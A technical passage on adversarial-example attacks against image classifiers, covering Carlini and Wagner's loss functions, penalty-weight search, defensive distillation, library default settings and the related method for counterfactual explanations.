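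The losses $f_1$ and $f_5$ are forms of cross-entropy, and both contain errors. The sign of $f_1$ is wrong, so minimising it would lower the target's probability. With the sign reversed, $f_1$ is at most zero when $F_t \ge 0.37$, which doesn't guarantee that the target is the most probable class, because another class may have 0.6. The formula for $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. Its simplest repair, $-\log(2F_t)$, is at most zero when $F_t \ge 0.5$. The repaired losses differ only by a constant and so have the same gradient, but their results in the experiment differed, so the code must have used a different formula for at least one of them.

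The losses $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ use probabilities. Both $f_2$ and $f_3$ meet the condition if ties count as success. The loss $f_4$ is stricter than necessary, because with three or more classes the target can be the most likely class with a probability below 0.5.

The logit losses, $f_6$ and $f_7$, also meet the condition. $f_6$ is the hinge on the logit margin, which is an exact penalty for ReLU networks, and $f_7$ is its smooth counterpart. With two classes, $f_7$ equals cross-entropy minus $\log 2$. With more classes, it depends only on the target's logit and the largest other logit.

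For untargeted attacks, *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) checks the corresponding property of the logit margin, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct class's logit. The margin is negative when the classification is correct and zero or positive when it is wrong, with ties counted as errors. No single value of cross-entropy separates correct classifications from errors in this way, as a ten-class example in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows. The first output gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and every other class 0.1. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and that same wrong class 0.51. Only the second output is an error, but its cross-entropy is 0.71, compared with 2.21 for the first. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the first output, which is still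 classified correctly.

### The experiment

Carlini and Wagner tested every loss on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each instance they took 20 steps of binary search over the weight $c$, with 10,000 iterations at each weight of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to the recent gradients. They found the same ordering on CIFAR-10, so they printed only the MNIST figures. The table gives the mean L2 distortion, with the success rate in brackets, for the easiest target class of each image, a random one and the hardest one.

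| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (cross-entropy) | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| $f_2$ (probability margin) | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| $f_4$ (target's probability) | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| $f_6$ (logit hinge) | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |

The means cover only successful attacks, so the lower mean of $f_2$ for random targets (3.22, against 3.47 for $f_6$) does not show that it is the better loss. It failed on more than half of the instances, and its mean falls as the targets get harder, presumably because the attacks that would have needed large changes drop out of the average. Only $f_1$, $f_5$, $f_6$ and $f_7$ succeeded every time. Among these, $f_6$ gave the smallest changes, and $f_7$ was very close, at 3.53 for random targets. A smooth loss such as $f_7$ is not an exact penalty,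 but with 20 search steps the weight can evidently get close to the value that puts the minimum on the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses, but in their figures it is reliable and its results are only about 25% farther away than those of $f_6$. That seems better than failing half the time. The gap may be smaller, because the printed distances appear to be squared. The finished L2 attack, which uses $f_6$, has an average distortion of 1.76 for random targets on MNIST, which is 3.1 when squared. If the printed distances are squared, cross-entropy's changes are about 12% longer.

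### Why losses on probabilities stall

To explain the failures, Carlini and Wagner drew a straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images to its adversarial example. They found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the original image and steep near the boundary.

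A search leaves the original image only if a small step lowers the weighted loss by more than it adds to the distance. With the plain norm as the distance, a step of length $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon$. The weighted loss falls by about $c\,|\nabla f(x)|\,\epsilon$, so the search moves only if

$$c > \frac{1}{|\nabla f(x)|}$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. The weight $c$ must therefore exceed a million at the start but only needs to be about 2 at the end, so no single value suits both places. When the paper tried weights from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average weight for $f_4$ was $10^6$.

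Squaring the norm leads to the same outcome. The squared distance has zero slope at the original image, so the search always starts to move, but if the loss gradient is tiny, it moves only a tiny distance before the two terms balance.

A one-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. Let the distance be $\delta^2$ and the logit margin $14 - 7\delta$, with two classes, so that the boundary is at $\delta = 2$. At $\delta = 0$, the target's probability is just under one in a million, and the slope of $f_4$ has a magnitude of about 0.000006, compared with 1.75 at the boundary. A weight of about 8 is enough to make the boundary the global minimum, but gradient descent from $\delta = 0$ stops almost at once unless the weight is above roughly 18,000. With that weight, the gradient of the weighted loss near the boundary is about 7,900 times that of the distance. The logit hinge has a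 slope of magnitude 7 all the way to the boundary, so any weight above 0.57 both makes the boundary the global minimum and lets gradient descent reach it.

Too much weight on the penalty makes the first steps greedy in an image, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Those steps mostly lower the classification loss instead of keeping the change to the image small. The excess weight does little harm in one dimension, because there is only one direction to move in.

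Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to $f_1$, and even give the $2^{-20}$ figure for that loss, but it doesn't fit true cross-entropy. The gradient of the target's cross-entropy is

$$\nabla(-\log F_t) = -(1 - F_t)\,\nabla Z_t + \sum_{i \ne t} F_i\, \nabla Z_i$$

At the original image, $F_t$ is close to 0 and the original class has a probability close to 1, so the expression is approximately the gradient of the original class's logit minus the gradient of the target's. This is also the gradient of $f_6$. The logarithm cancels the flatness of the probability. In the example above, cross-entropy starts with a slope of magnitude 7, just as the hinge does. Cross-entropy more likely produces larger distortions because, unlike the hinge, it keeps falling after the target has the highest logit, and it also falls when the target's lead grows over classes that already have lower logits.

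Cross-entropy does stall in an untargeted attack, where the attacker tries to raise the loss of the correct class $y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient for this case:

$$\nabla(-\log F_y) = (F_y - 1)\,\nabla Z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} F_i\, \nabla Z_i$$

If the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, $F_y - 1$ and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) add in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that cross-entropy has no upper bound, so it can dominate the distance once it starts to grow. They kept cross-entropy in their attack but rescaled its gradient to length 1 before every step, so that its size no longer varies.

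### Asking for a more confident result

For their finished attack Carlini and Wagner added a confidence parameter $\kappa \ge 0$ to the hinge:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With $\kappa = 0$ this is $f_6$. With a larger $\kappa$ the loss keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$, and then it is flat. Apart from a constant, it is the hinge for a stricter constraint, so the theory of exact penalties still applies, with the boundary farther away. For example, if the margin is $2 - \delta$ and the distance is $\delta^2$, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 moves the solution from $\delta = 2$ to $\delta = 3$ and increases the required weight from 4 to 6.

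An attacker might accept the extra distance because confident examples are more likely to fool a second model. To test this, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and tried the resulting examples on the other. The share that also fooled the second network rose linearly as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled off near 100%. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa = 0$ when looking for the smallest change.

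### Keeping the pixels valid

The weighted sum does not restrict pixels to the valid range of 0 to 1, so Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of enforcing that range during optimisation.

Projection clips the image after each step. The second method lets the optimiser's variables leave the range but evaluates $f$ on the clipped image instead of on $x + \delta$. Projection can interfere with momentum, and this method avoids that, but it creates flat spots. Once a variable is well above 1, small changes to it leave the clipped pixel at 1, so the derivative is zero even when a lower value would be better.

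The third method is a change of variables. The optimiser works on an unrestricted number $w_i$ for each pixel, and the pixel's value is

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel is valid whatever the optimiser does, but the gradient is weaker near the ends of the range. The derivative of $x'_i$ with respect to $w_i$ is $2x'_i(1 - x'_i)$, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite $w_i$, so the published code stretches the range very slightly.

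For random targets on MNIST, the three methods gave these mean distortions and success rates:

| Loss | Projection | Clipping in the objective | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 4.11 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) |
| $f_2$ | 15.06 (74%) | 8.99 (63%) | 3.22 (44%) |
| $f_4$ | 7.60 (71%) | 7.49 (71%) | 4.03 (55%) |
| $f_6$ | 3.41 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |

With $f_6$, projection and tanh differ by 2%, and clipping in the objective is about 20% worse than projection. The final L2 attack uses tanh, but on these figures projection would have done as well. The method matters far more for $f_2$, where switching from tanh to projection raises the success rate from 44% to 74% but more than quadruples the mean distortion.

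None of the methods produces the whole-number brightness levels that an image file uses, so Carlini and Wagner rounded each pixel to the nearest of 256 levels at the end. Rounding can undo a very small attack. When they needed to repair one, they searched for a fix by changing single pixels by one level at a time, and this search never failed.

### Defensive distillation and the scale of the logits

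Losses on logits also have a weakness, which is that they depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 leaves every label unchanged, but it makes the gradient of $f_6$ 100 times larger and the weight at which the penalty becomes exact 100 times smaller. The same change pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, where their gradients vanish.

A defence called defensive distillation relied on this effect, apparently by accident. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" $T$, for example 100, before the softmax. This network's probabilities for the training images become the labels for a second network of the same size, trained at the same temperature. The defender then deploys the second network without the division. Because it has learned to give confident answers after dividing by $T$, its logits are about $T$ times larger than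 usual. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one with $T = 100$.

With logits this large, the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds them to 0. The gradient rounds to 0 as well, so the L-BFGS attack with cross-entropy stopped without making progress. In exact arithmetic, the logarithm in cross-entropy would prevent this, but it can't once the program has rounded the probability to 0. The defence's inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

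Carlini and Wagner found that distilled networks still had adversarial examples and that L-BFGS could find them again with the logit loss. They also suggested fixing the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax. Their own L2 attack succeeded on every distilled network. For random targets, distillation raised the average distortion from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They describe this as almost no added value, which is fair for a defence that was said to stop nearly all attacks, though the CIFAR-10 figure almost doubled. On MNIST they also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found no relation between it and the mean distance. The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after the division by $T$, for reasons that remained unexplained.

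The same failure can occur in undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. On one network, a ResNet-20, the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles they tested, 500 filled and 500 empty. They traced this to rounding in outputs that were already 1.0 and 0.0. A linear classifier trained on the same images had no zero gradients. Croce and Hein showed the effect of logit scale on a defended CIFAR-10 model. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and projected gradient descent on cross-entropy achieved little until they divided the logits by a constant.

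The logit hinge still works when logits are large because its gradient grows instead of vanishing, and the search over $c$ can compensate for the larger scale if its range is wide enough. Fixed settings such as $\kappa$ don't adjust to the scale. On an ordinary network, $\kappa = 20$ means a large lead, but when the logits are 100 times larger, it is equivalent to a lead of only about 0.2 on the ordinary scale. In the transfer experiment, examples made on an ordinary network needed $\kappa = 40$ to fool a distilled network every time. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by varying factors as a defence, so that the objective fluctuates for attackers who can see only the model's scores.

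### The difference of logits ratio

Dividing one difference of logits by another removes the scale. Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, for untargeted attacks:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $Z_{\pi_1}$ and $Z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attacker maximises the loss, which lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and is positive for a misclassified one. Suppose the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct. The loss is then $-2/4 = -0.5$. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives $-200/400$, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged.

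The ratio needs at least three classes. With two, the only possible denominator would be the difference in the numerator, so the loss would be constant apart from its sign. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator, the logit margin, for their ballot classifiers. This overcame the zero gradients, but the loss still depends on the scale of the logits.

For a target class $t$, Croce and Hein replaced the numerator with $Z_y - Z_t$ and the third-largest logit with the average of the third and fourth. Without that second change, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target ranked third. Their version cannot serve as a constraint, because it compares the target only with the original class. If the original class has a logit of 1, the target 2 and some other class 3, the loss is positive although the target has lost. Rony and colleagues corrected this for their augmented Lagrangian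 attack:

$$\mathrm{tDLR}^+(x, t) = \frac{2\,\big(\max_{j \ne t} Z_j - Z_t\big)}{2Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3} - Z_{\pi_4}}$$

The numerator is twice the logit margin, so the ratio is negative only when the target class has the largest logit. Clipping the ratio at zero would give a hinge that does not depend on the scale of the logits. This hinge would still be an exact penalty for ReLU networks, because the denominator is bounded over the valid images.

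Most of the evidence on DLR comes from fixed-budget attacks. Croce and Hein compared three losses on 43 models trained to withstand L-infinity attacks. With their own version of projected gradient descent, the models still classified an average of 54.0% of images correctly under attack with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit margin and 48.5% with DLR, so DLR gave the strongest attack on average. On individual models, the logit margin was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. For models trained against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

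Rony and colleagues report a large gap between two minimum-norm attacks on one robustly trained MNIST network, CROWN-IBP. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on fewer than 3% of images, even with 10,000 iterations at each of nine weights. The augmented Lagrangian attack, which uses the ratio, succeeded on every image with 1,000 iterations. The two attacks also adjust their weights differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the loss alone.

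A loss on probabilities can work best when there is no distance term to balance. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability, which is the untargeted counterpart of $f_2$ without its cutoff at zero. In fixed-budget attacks on 29 adversarially trained models, this loss lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points more than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin. Under an L-infinity budget, each step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a gradient of $2^{-20}$ moves the image as far as one of $2^{-1}$, provided that it hasn't rounded to zero. As a penalty, $f_2$ fails because the same small gradient has to outweigh the gradient of the distance term in a weighted sum.

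## How is the penalty weight chosen?

The penalty weight has to be large enough for the attack to succeed and, with most losses, not much larger. The right value depends on the network, the image and the target class, so a program has to find it by trial. Each trial is a complete run of the inner loop, so trying several weights multiplies the attack's computation by roughly the number tried.

### Doubling and bisection

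The simplest schedule starts with a weight that is far too small and multiplies it by a constant after every failure. Carlini and Wagner do this in their attacks for the L0 and L-infinity distances. They start with a very low weight, such as $c = 10^{-4}$, double it until the attack succeeds, and give up once it passes a ceiling such as $10^{10}$. With these values, the attack runs at most 47 times. Without a ceiling, the program would never stop if gradient descent failed on an image at every weight.

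Doubling can give a weight up to twice the smallest successful one, and the effect on the size of the change depends on the loss. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the distance is $\delta^2$ and the logit margin is $2 - \delta$, so the smallest successful change is 2. With the hinge, doubling from $10^{-4}$ fails at $c \approx 3.28$ and succeeds at $c \approx 6.55$, where the minimum is at exactly $\delta = 2$. With cross-entropy, it fails at $c \approx 6.55$ and succeeds at $c \approx 13.1$, where it returns $\delta \approx 2.49$, about 25% larger than necessary.

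Bisection removes most of this overshoot. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the L-BFGS attack as raising the weight until the attack succeeds and then, optionally, bisecting the last interval. (Like Szegedy and colleagues, they write the weight on the distance, but the description fits only a weight on the loss.)

For their L2 attack, Carlini and Wagner use what they call a modified binary search. The program remembers the largest weight that has failed and the smallest that has succeeded, and tries the midpoint next. Until the first success there is no upper end, so it multiplies the weight by ten instead. On the one-dimensional example with cross-entropy, starting from $c = 1$ and minimising exactly, the search runs as follows:

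| Run | Weight $c$ | Minimum at $\delta$ | Result | Interval after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | fails | above 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.22 | succeeds | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.63 | fails | 5.5 to 10 |
| 4 | 7.75 | 1.97 | fails | 7.75 to 10 |
| 5 | 8.875 | 2.10 | succeeds | 7.75 to 8.875 |
| 6 | 8.3125 | 2.04 | succeeds | 7.75 to 8.3125 |

The interval narrows toward $c = 8$, the only weight that puts the minimum on the boundary. By the ninth run, the best result is about 2.004. With the hinge, the second run would have returned exactly 2, and no other run could have improved on it.

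### The search as a program

In the pseudocode below, $K$ is the number of weights to try and $N$ the number of iterations at each.

```
best = none;  best_distance = infinity
low = 0;  high = infinity;  c = 0.001
start = x

repeat K times:
    x' = start;  reset the optimiser
    succeeded = false;  last_value = infinity

    repeat N times:
        if the classifier assigns x' the target class:
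            succeeded = true
            if D(x, x') < best_distance:
                best = x';  best_distance = D(x, x')
        after every N/10 iterations:
            value = D(x, x') + c * f(x')
            if value is no lower than last_value: end this run
            last_value = value
        x' = one optimiser step on D(x, x') + c * f(x'),
             kept within the valid range

    if succeeded: high = min(high, c)
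    else:         low  = max(low, c)

    if high is finite: c = (low + high) / 2
    else:              c = 10 * c
    if c > ceiling: stop

    start = x        # cold start; a warm start uses x' or best

return best
```

Carlini's code for the L2 attack, *l2 attack*, starts with a penalty weight of 0.001 and tries $K = 9$ weights, with at most $N = 10{,}000$ optimization steps for each. It restarts the optimization from scratch at every weight.

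The program returns the adversarial example closest to the original input from the whole search, which may not come from the last run or the smallest successful weight. It checks every point in each run, because a run can end on the failing side of the boundary just after passing through a good adversarial example.

The search has to reset the variable `succeeded` for each run. In the version printed in *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the corresponding test uses the best example found so far in any run. Once one run has succeeded, that test always passes, so the weight can only fall, even if every later run fails. The lower bound and the first weight are also both 0.001. If that weight succeeds, the midpoint is 0.001 again, so the search tries the same weight again. With a lower bound of zero, the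 next weight would be 0.0005.

A warm start begins a run from the result of an earlier one. Carlini and Wagner use warm starts in their L0 attack, which solves a series of L2 problems with fewer and fewer pixels free to change. Successive problems often have similar solutions, so each run needs far fewer iterations.

A warm start can change which weights succeed. In the earlier example with a steep drop, descent on the hinge from the original input reaches the boundary at $\delta = 2.1$ only if $c$ is above 8. Descent that starts at 2.1 stays there as long as $c$ is above 0.42. At $c = 5.5$, a cold start therefore fails, but a warm start from an earlier success works. But a warm start also keeps the search near the example it already has, so it may miss a closer one in another direction.

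### Where bisection goes wrong

Bisection relies on the earlier proof that, under exact minimisation, raising the weight never increases the loss or shortens the distance. With the hinge loss, every weight larger than a successful one therefore also succeeds, so a failure rules out all smaller weights.

The argument is weaker for cross-entropy with three or more classes, even if the minimisation is exact, because no single value of the loss separates success from failure. A larger weight could in principle give an input with a lower loss that is no longer classified as the target, and the search would then discard the smaller weights that worked.

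Real runs are also short, so the result can depend on the weight even when the exact minimum does not. In the one-dimensional example with the hinge as the loss, the exact minimum is at $\delta = 2$ for every weight of 4 or more. Suppose that gradient descent starts from $\delta = 0$ and takes only five steps, each 0.1 times the gradient. At $c = 5$, it reaches only 1.68 and the attack fails. At $c = 6$, it reaches 2.02. At $c = 100$, the first step jumps to 10, and the distance term pulls the point back to 4.10 over the next four steps, which leaves a change about twice as large as at $c = 6$.

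The toy example resembles Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST, in which weights above 1 gave more distant examples. The cause was probably different in their experiments, because they mostly used Adam. Adam rescales its steps, so a tenfold increase in the weight does not make the first step ten times longer. The larger weight still changes the balance between the two gradients, and so the direction of the later steps, which fits their explanation that large weights make descent greedy.

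Gradient descent can also fail at a large weight after succeeding at a smaller one. The large weight may lead the search to a different point, where the margin has a local minimum above zero. The program then records a failure, raises the lower end of its interval and never again tries the weights below it.

Carlini and Wagner measured how often the smallest successful weight is a good choice. The example it produced was within 5% of the best distance in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. "Best" means the closest example found at any weight, which may be farther away than the true minimum. With exact minimisation, the smallest successful weight would always have given the closest example. In 30% of cases its example was more than 5% farther away, so inexact minimisation evidently has a noticeable effect, and it is worth keeping the closest successful example from all runs.

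### How much the best weight varies

The best penalty weight varies from image to image, so a program searches for it separately for each one. Rony and colleagues' 2018 paper on decoupling direction and norm plots the best weights that Carlini and Wagner's attack found for MNIST images in nine search steps. The weights ranged from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^5$ (32), a factor of about 65,000. Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed higher weights than ordinary networks.

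A linear approximation shows why the range is so wide. Suppose that the logit margin starts at $m$ and falls by $g$ per unit of L2 distance in the steepest direction. The nearest successful point is then at a distance of $m/g$. With the squared norm as $D$, the minimum is $m^2/g^2$, and the hinge becomes exact at the rate at which this minimum rises with $m$:

$$c = \frac{2m}{g^2}$$

For the margin $2 - \delta$ this gives the familiar threshold of 4. Halving the slope $g$ quadruples the weight, and doubling the starting margin $m$ doubles it. Both $g$ and $m$ vary from image to image, and $m$ is larger for images that the network classifies with great confidence. Adversarial training aims to reduce $g$ by making the network's output change less under small perturbations, so the shift towards higher weights is expected.

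A shared weight of 1 would be too low for the MNIST images that need 32, and about 2,000 times the best value for the images that need the smallest weight. A shared weight of 32 would presumably succeed more often but change most images more than necessary. The search therefore keeps a separate weight and interval for each image. It can still process many images together. Carlini and Wagner ran hundreds of attacks at once on a graphics processor, which made their L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster.

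### Step size, iterations and restarts

Each iteration uses two queries, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass. An attack with $K$ weights, $N$ iterations at each and $R$ starting points takes up to $2RKN$ queries per image and target class. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses, with 20 weights and 10,000 iterations at each, could use 400,000 queries. Ten random starting points at every weight would multiply that by ten, and trying all nine wrong classes of an MNIST image would multiply it by another factor of nine.

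Much of this computation improves the result only slightly. Carlini and Wagner ran Adam for 10,000 iterations "for completeness", but found that 1,000 were enough to come within 5% of the optimum 92% of the time. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum gave results of the same quality but converged much more slowly.

Stopping early reduces computation substantially. Rony and colleagues ran the attack with nine weights and up to 10,000 iterations at each, for a maximum of 90,000 gradients per image. With early stopping, untargeted attacks used about 54,000 gradients on MNIST, 36,000 on CIFAR-10 and 21,000 on ImageNet, or roughly 108,000, 72,000 and 43,000 queries. On one graphics card, 1,000 MNIST images took 14 minutes, but 1,000 ImageNet photographs took more than 35 hours because each pass through the larger network is much slower.

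They also tested the attack with only 100 iterations in total, either all at one fixed weight or split across four weights. For each dataset they tried five step sizes and seven starting weights, from 0.001 to 1,000, and kept the pair with the lowest median distance. The table shows results for each image's hardest target class, with distances averaged over successful attacks only.

| Weights × iterations | MNIST success | MNIST mean L2 | ImageNet success | ImageNet mean L2 |
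|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 31.7% | 2.61 | 66.2% | 2.30 |
| 4 × 25 | 69.9% | 5.01 | 80.6% | 8.73 |
| 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 2.54 | 100% | 2.22 |

When every image shares one weight, the attack fails on most of the hardest MNIST targets even if the weight is tuned, although some of the failures must be due to the short run. Splitting the budget across four weights more than doubles the success rate on MNIST, but 25 iterations are too few to bring the example back towards the original image. The distances in the first row are short partly because the attack succeeded mainly on images that needed small changes.

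The starting weight matters more when the search tries only a few weights. Hsu and colleagues compared two ways of dividing 40 iterations in a related problem, finding inputs that an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) reconstructs at least as well as the original. The search succeeded on 9% of MNIST images with two weights and 20 iterations each, and on 93.5% with four weights and 10 iterations each. Most of the difference probably comes from the range of weights tried. The search starts at 0.001 and multiplies by ten each time, so two weights reach only 0.01, whereas four can reach 1.

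The step size also has to suit the number of iterations. An Adam step rarely changes a variable by more than the step size, so 50 steps of 0.01 can move each variable by about 0.5. Under the tanh change of variables, this can take a pixel from 0.5 to about 0.73, but a pixel at 0.01 can only reach about 0.03. A larger step size extends the range but gives a coarser result. After tuning on MNIST, Rony and colleagues chose a step size of 0.1 for the single run of 100 iterations and 0.5 for the runs of 25.

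### What software libraries run under the same name

Researchers who test a defence usually call the attack from a library, and papers often call it just "C&W". The default settings differ widely between libraries. Foolbox keeps the values in Carlini's code. CleverHans used shorter runs in late 2018, according to a parameter list posted to its discussion group (AT, 2018, *implementing Carlini-Wagner attack*). MindSpore has the same values as CleverHans (*Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*). The defaults in ARES, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks allow far fewer iterations.

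| Implementation | Weights tried | Iterations at each | First weight | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 9 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| CleverHans (2018) | 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| MindArmour | 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Torchattacks | 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.01 |

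The budgets range from 50 to 90,000 iterations. Foolbox matches the original on all four settings, but according to its documentation, early stopping ends a run as soon as it finds an adversarial example. Taken literally, that rule would skip the later iterations in which the distance term pulls the example closer to the input, such as the steps from 10 down to 4.10 in the toy example.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox replaces Adam's fixed step size with a line search, which its documentation describes as a major difference from the original. The search can halve or double the step up to five times, so the toolbox's ten iterations do more than ten ordinary ones. For the L-infinity attack, the toolbox starts the weight at 0.00001 and doubles it up to a limit of 20, far below the $10^{10}$ that Carlini and Wagner suggest as a ceiling for their L0 attack. An image that needs a higher weight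 therefore counts as a failure unless the user raises the limit.

Torchattacks does not search over the weight because, according to its documentation, the search takes too much time. It runs only the inner loop at a single weight, $c = 1$ by default, which is a different method from the one Carlini and Wagner evaluated. The documentation also includes a warning that the default weight rarely produces adversarial images and that users should try a higher one "like 1". This warning appears to date from when the default was lower.

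Two details of the Torchattacks code can weaken the attack further. Every five steps (with the default of 50 steps), it adds up the objective over the whole batch and stops if the total has risen, so the result for one image can depend on which other images are in the batch. It also doesn't stretch the range when converting pixels to tanh variables, as the original code does, so a pixel at exactly 0 or 1 starts at an infinite value and never changes. On MNIST this freezes the black background, which makes up most of the image.

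When the attack fails, Torchattacks returns the original image. A user who counts only successes may conclude that the model is robust, although a search over larger weights might have found an adversarial example. A reported "C&W" result therefore means little without stating how many weights were tried, how many iterations were run at each, the first weight and the step size.

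## How do counterfactual explanations use the same scheme?

Wachter and colleagues compute counterfactual explanations with the same two loops as the early attacks, but their loss is different. Carlini and Wagner ask for a class, whereas Wachter and colleagues ask for a score $y'$, such as an average grade or a risk of 0.5. The loss is the squared difference between the model's output $f(x')$ and that score. With $c$ for the weight they call $\lambda$, their objective is

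$$\min_{x'} \; \max_{c \ge 0} \; c\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + D(x, x')$$

For a fixed $x'$, the inner maximum is infinite if the output misses $y'$ by any amount, because the first term grows without limit as $c$ grows. If the output equals $y'$, the first term is zero for every $c$ and the maximum is just the distance. The outer minimisation therefore gives the closest input whose output equals the target score. This is equivalent to the constrained problem, with the condition $f(x') = y'$ in place of the condition on the class.

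A program can't carry out the maximisation first, because the result is infinite for almost every input. In practice, Wachter and colleagues reverse the order: they minimise over $x'$ at a fixed weight $c$, raise $c$, and repeat until the output is close enough to $y'$. If the score is continuous and the inputs are bounded, the minimum of the weighted sum rises towards the true minimum distance as $c$ grows, so reversing the order doesn't change the result in the limit. This fails for a signed logit margin, as the cliff example showed.

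Wachter and colleagues used Adam for the inner loop but found that any optimiser that could train the classifier worked about equally well. To reduce the risk of ending in a poor local minimum, they started from several random inputs and kept the result with the lowest objective. The other minima can serve as alternative explanations, which is useful if the applicant can't act on the first one. The paper gives no starting weight, growth factor or tolerance, so developers of later programs had to choose their own.

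### What the squared loss leaves over

The squared loss is a quadratic penalty, so at a finite weight the search generally stops short of the target score. Suppose that the distance is $|\delta|$ and the score is $2 - \delta$ below its target. On the near side of the target, the slope of the weighted sum is $1 - 2c(2 - \delta)$, which is zero when

$$2 - \delta = \frac{1}{2c}$$

Reducing the gap to 0.05 requires a weight $c$ of 10, reducing it to 0.01 requires 50, and reducing it to 0.001 requires 500. If $c$ is below 0.25, the search stays at the original input. A hinge penalty on the same gap would reach the target exactly at any weight above 1.

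Large weights also slow the inner loop. If the distance is the squared L2 norm and the score is linear with a gradient of norm 1, the curvature of the weighted sum is $2 + 2c$ along the gradient and 2 in every direction that leaves the score unchanged. At $c = 1{,}000$, gradient descent is stable only with step sizes below about 0.001, and at that step size it takes roughly 350 iterations to halve an error in the flatter directions. Adam's separate scaling for each feature helps less when the steep direction mixes several features.

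### A target score and a class threshold

In one example, Wachter and colleagues use a small neural network that estimates the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage from eight variables. The search looks for changes to these variables that would bring a woman's score to 0.5. For one woman, it found a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, which gives a score of 0.51. If her original score was above 0.5, the search stopped slightly short of its target, as happens with a squared loss. A doctor who treats every score of 0.5 or more as high risk would still classify her as high risk at that insulin level.

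A tolerance allows scores on both sides of the target, unlike a class threshold, which allows scores on only one side. With a target of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, an approval probability of 0.46 would count as a solution even though the lender would still refuse the loan. A target of 1 avoids this problem but is higher than the class requires.

Seldon's explanation library, Alibi, uses the second option. Its *alibi.explainers.counterfactual* module defaults to a target probability of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, so a counterfactual needs a probability of at least 0.95. In the earlier loan example, the approval logit is the income in thousands of pounds minus 45, and the refusal logit is 0. Approval requires an income of £45,000, but an approval probability of 0.95 requires about £47,900.

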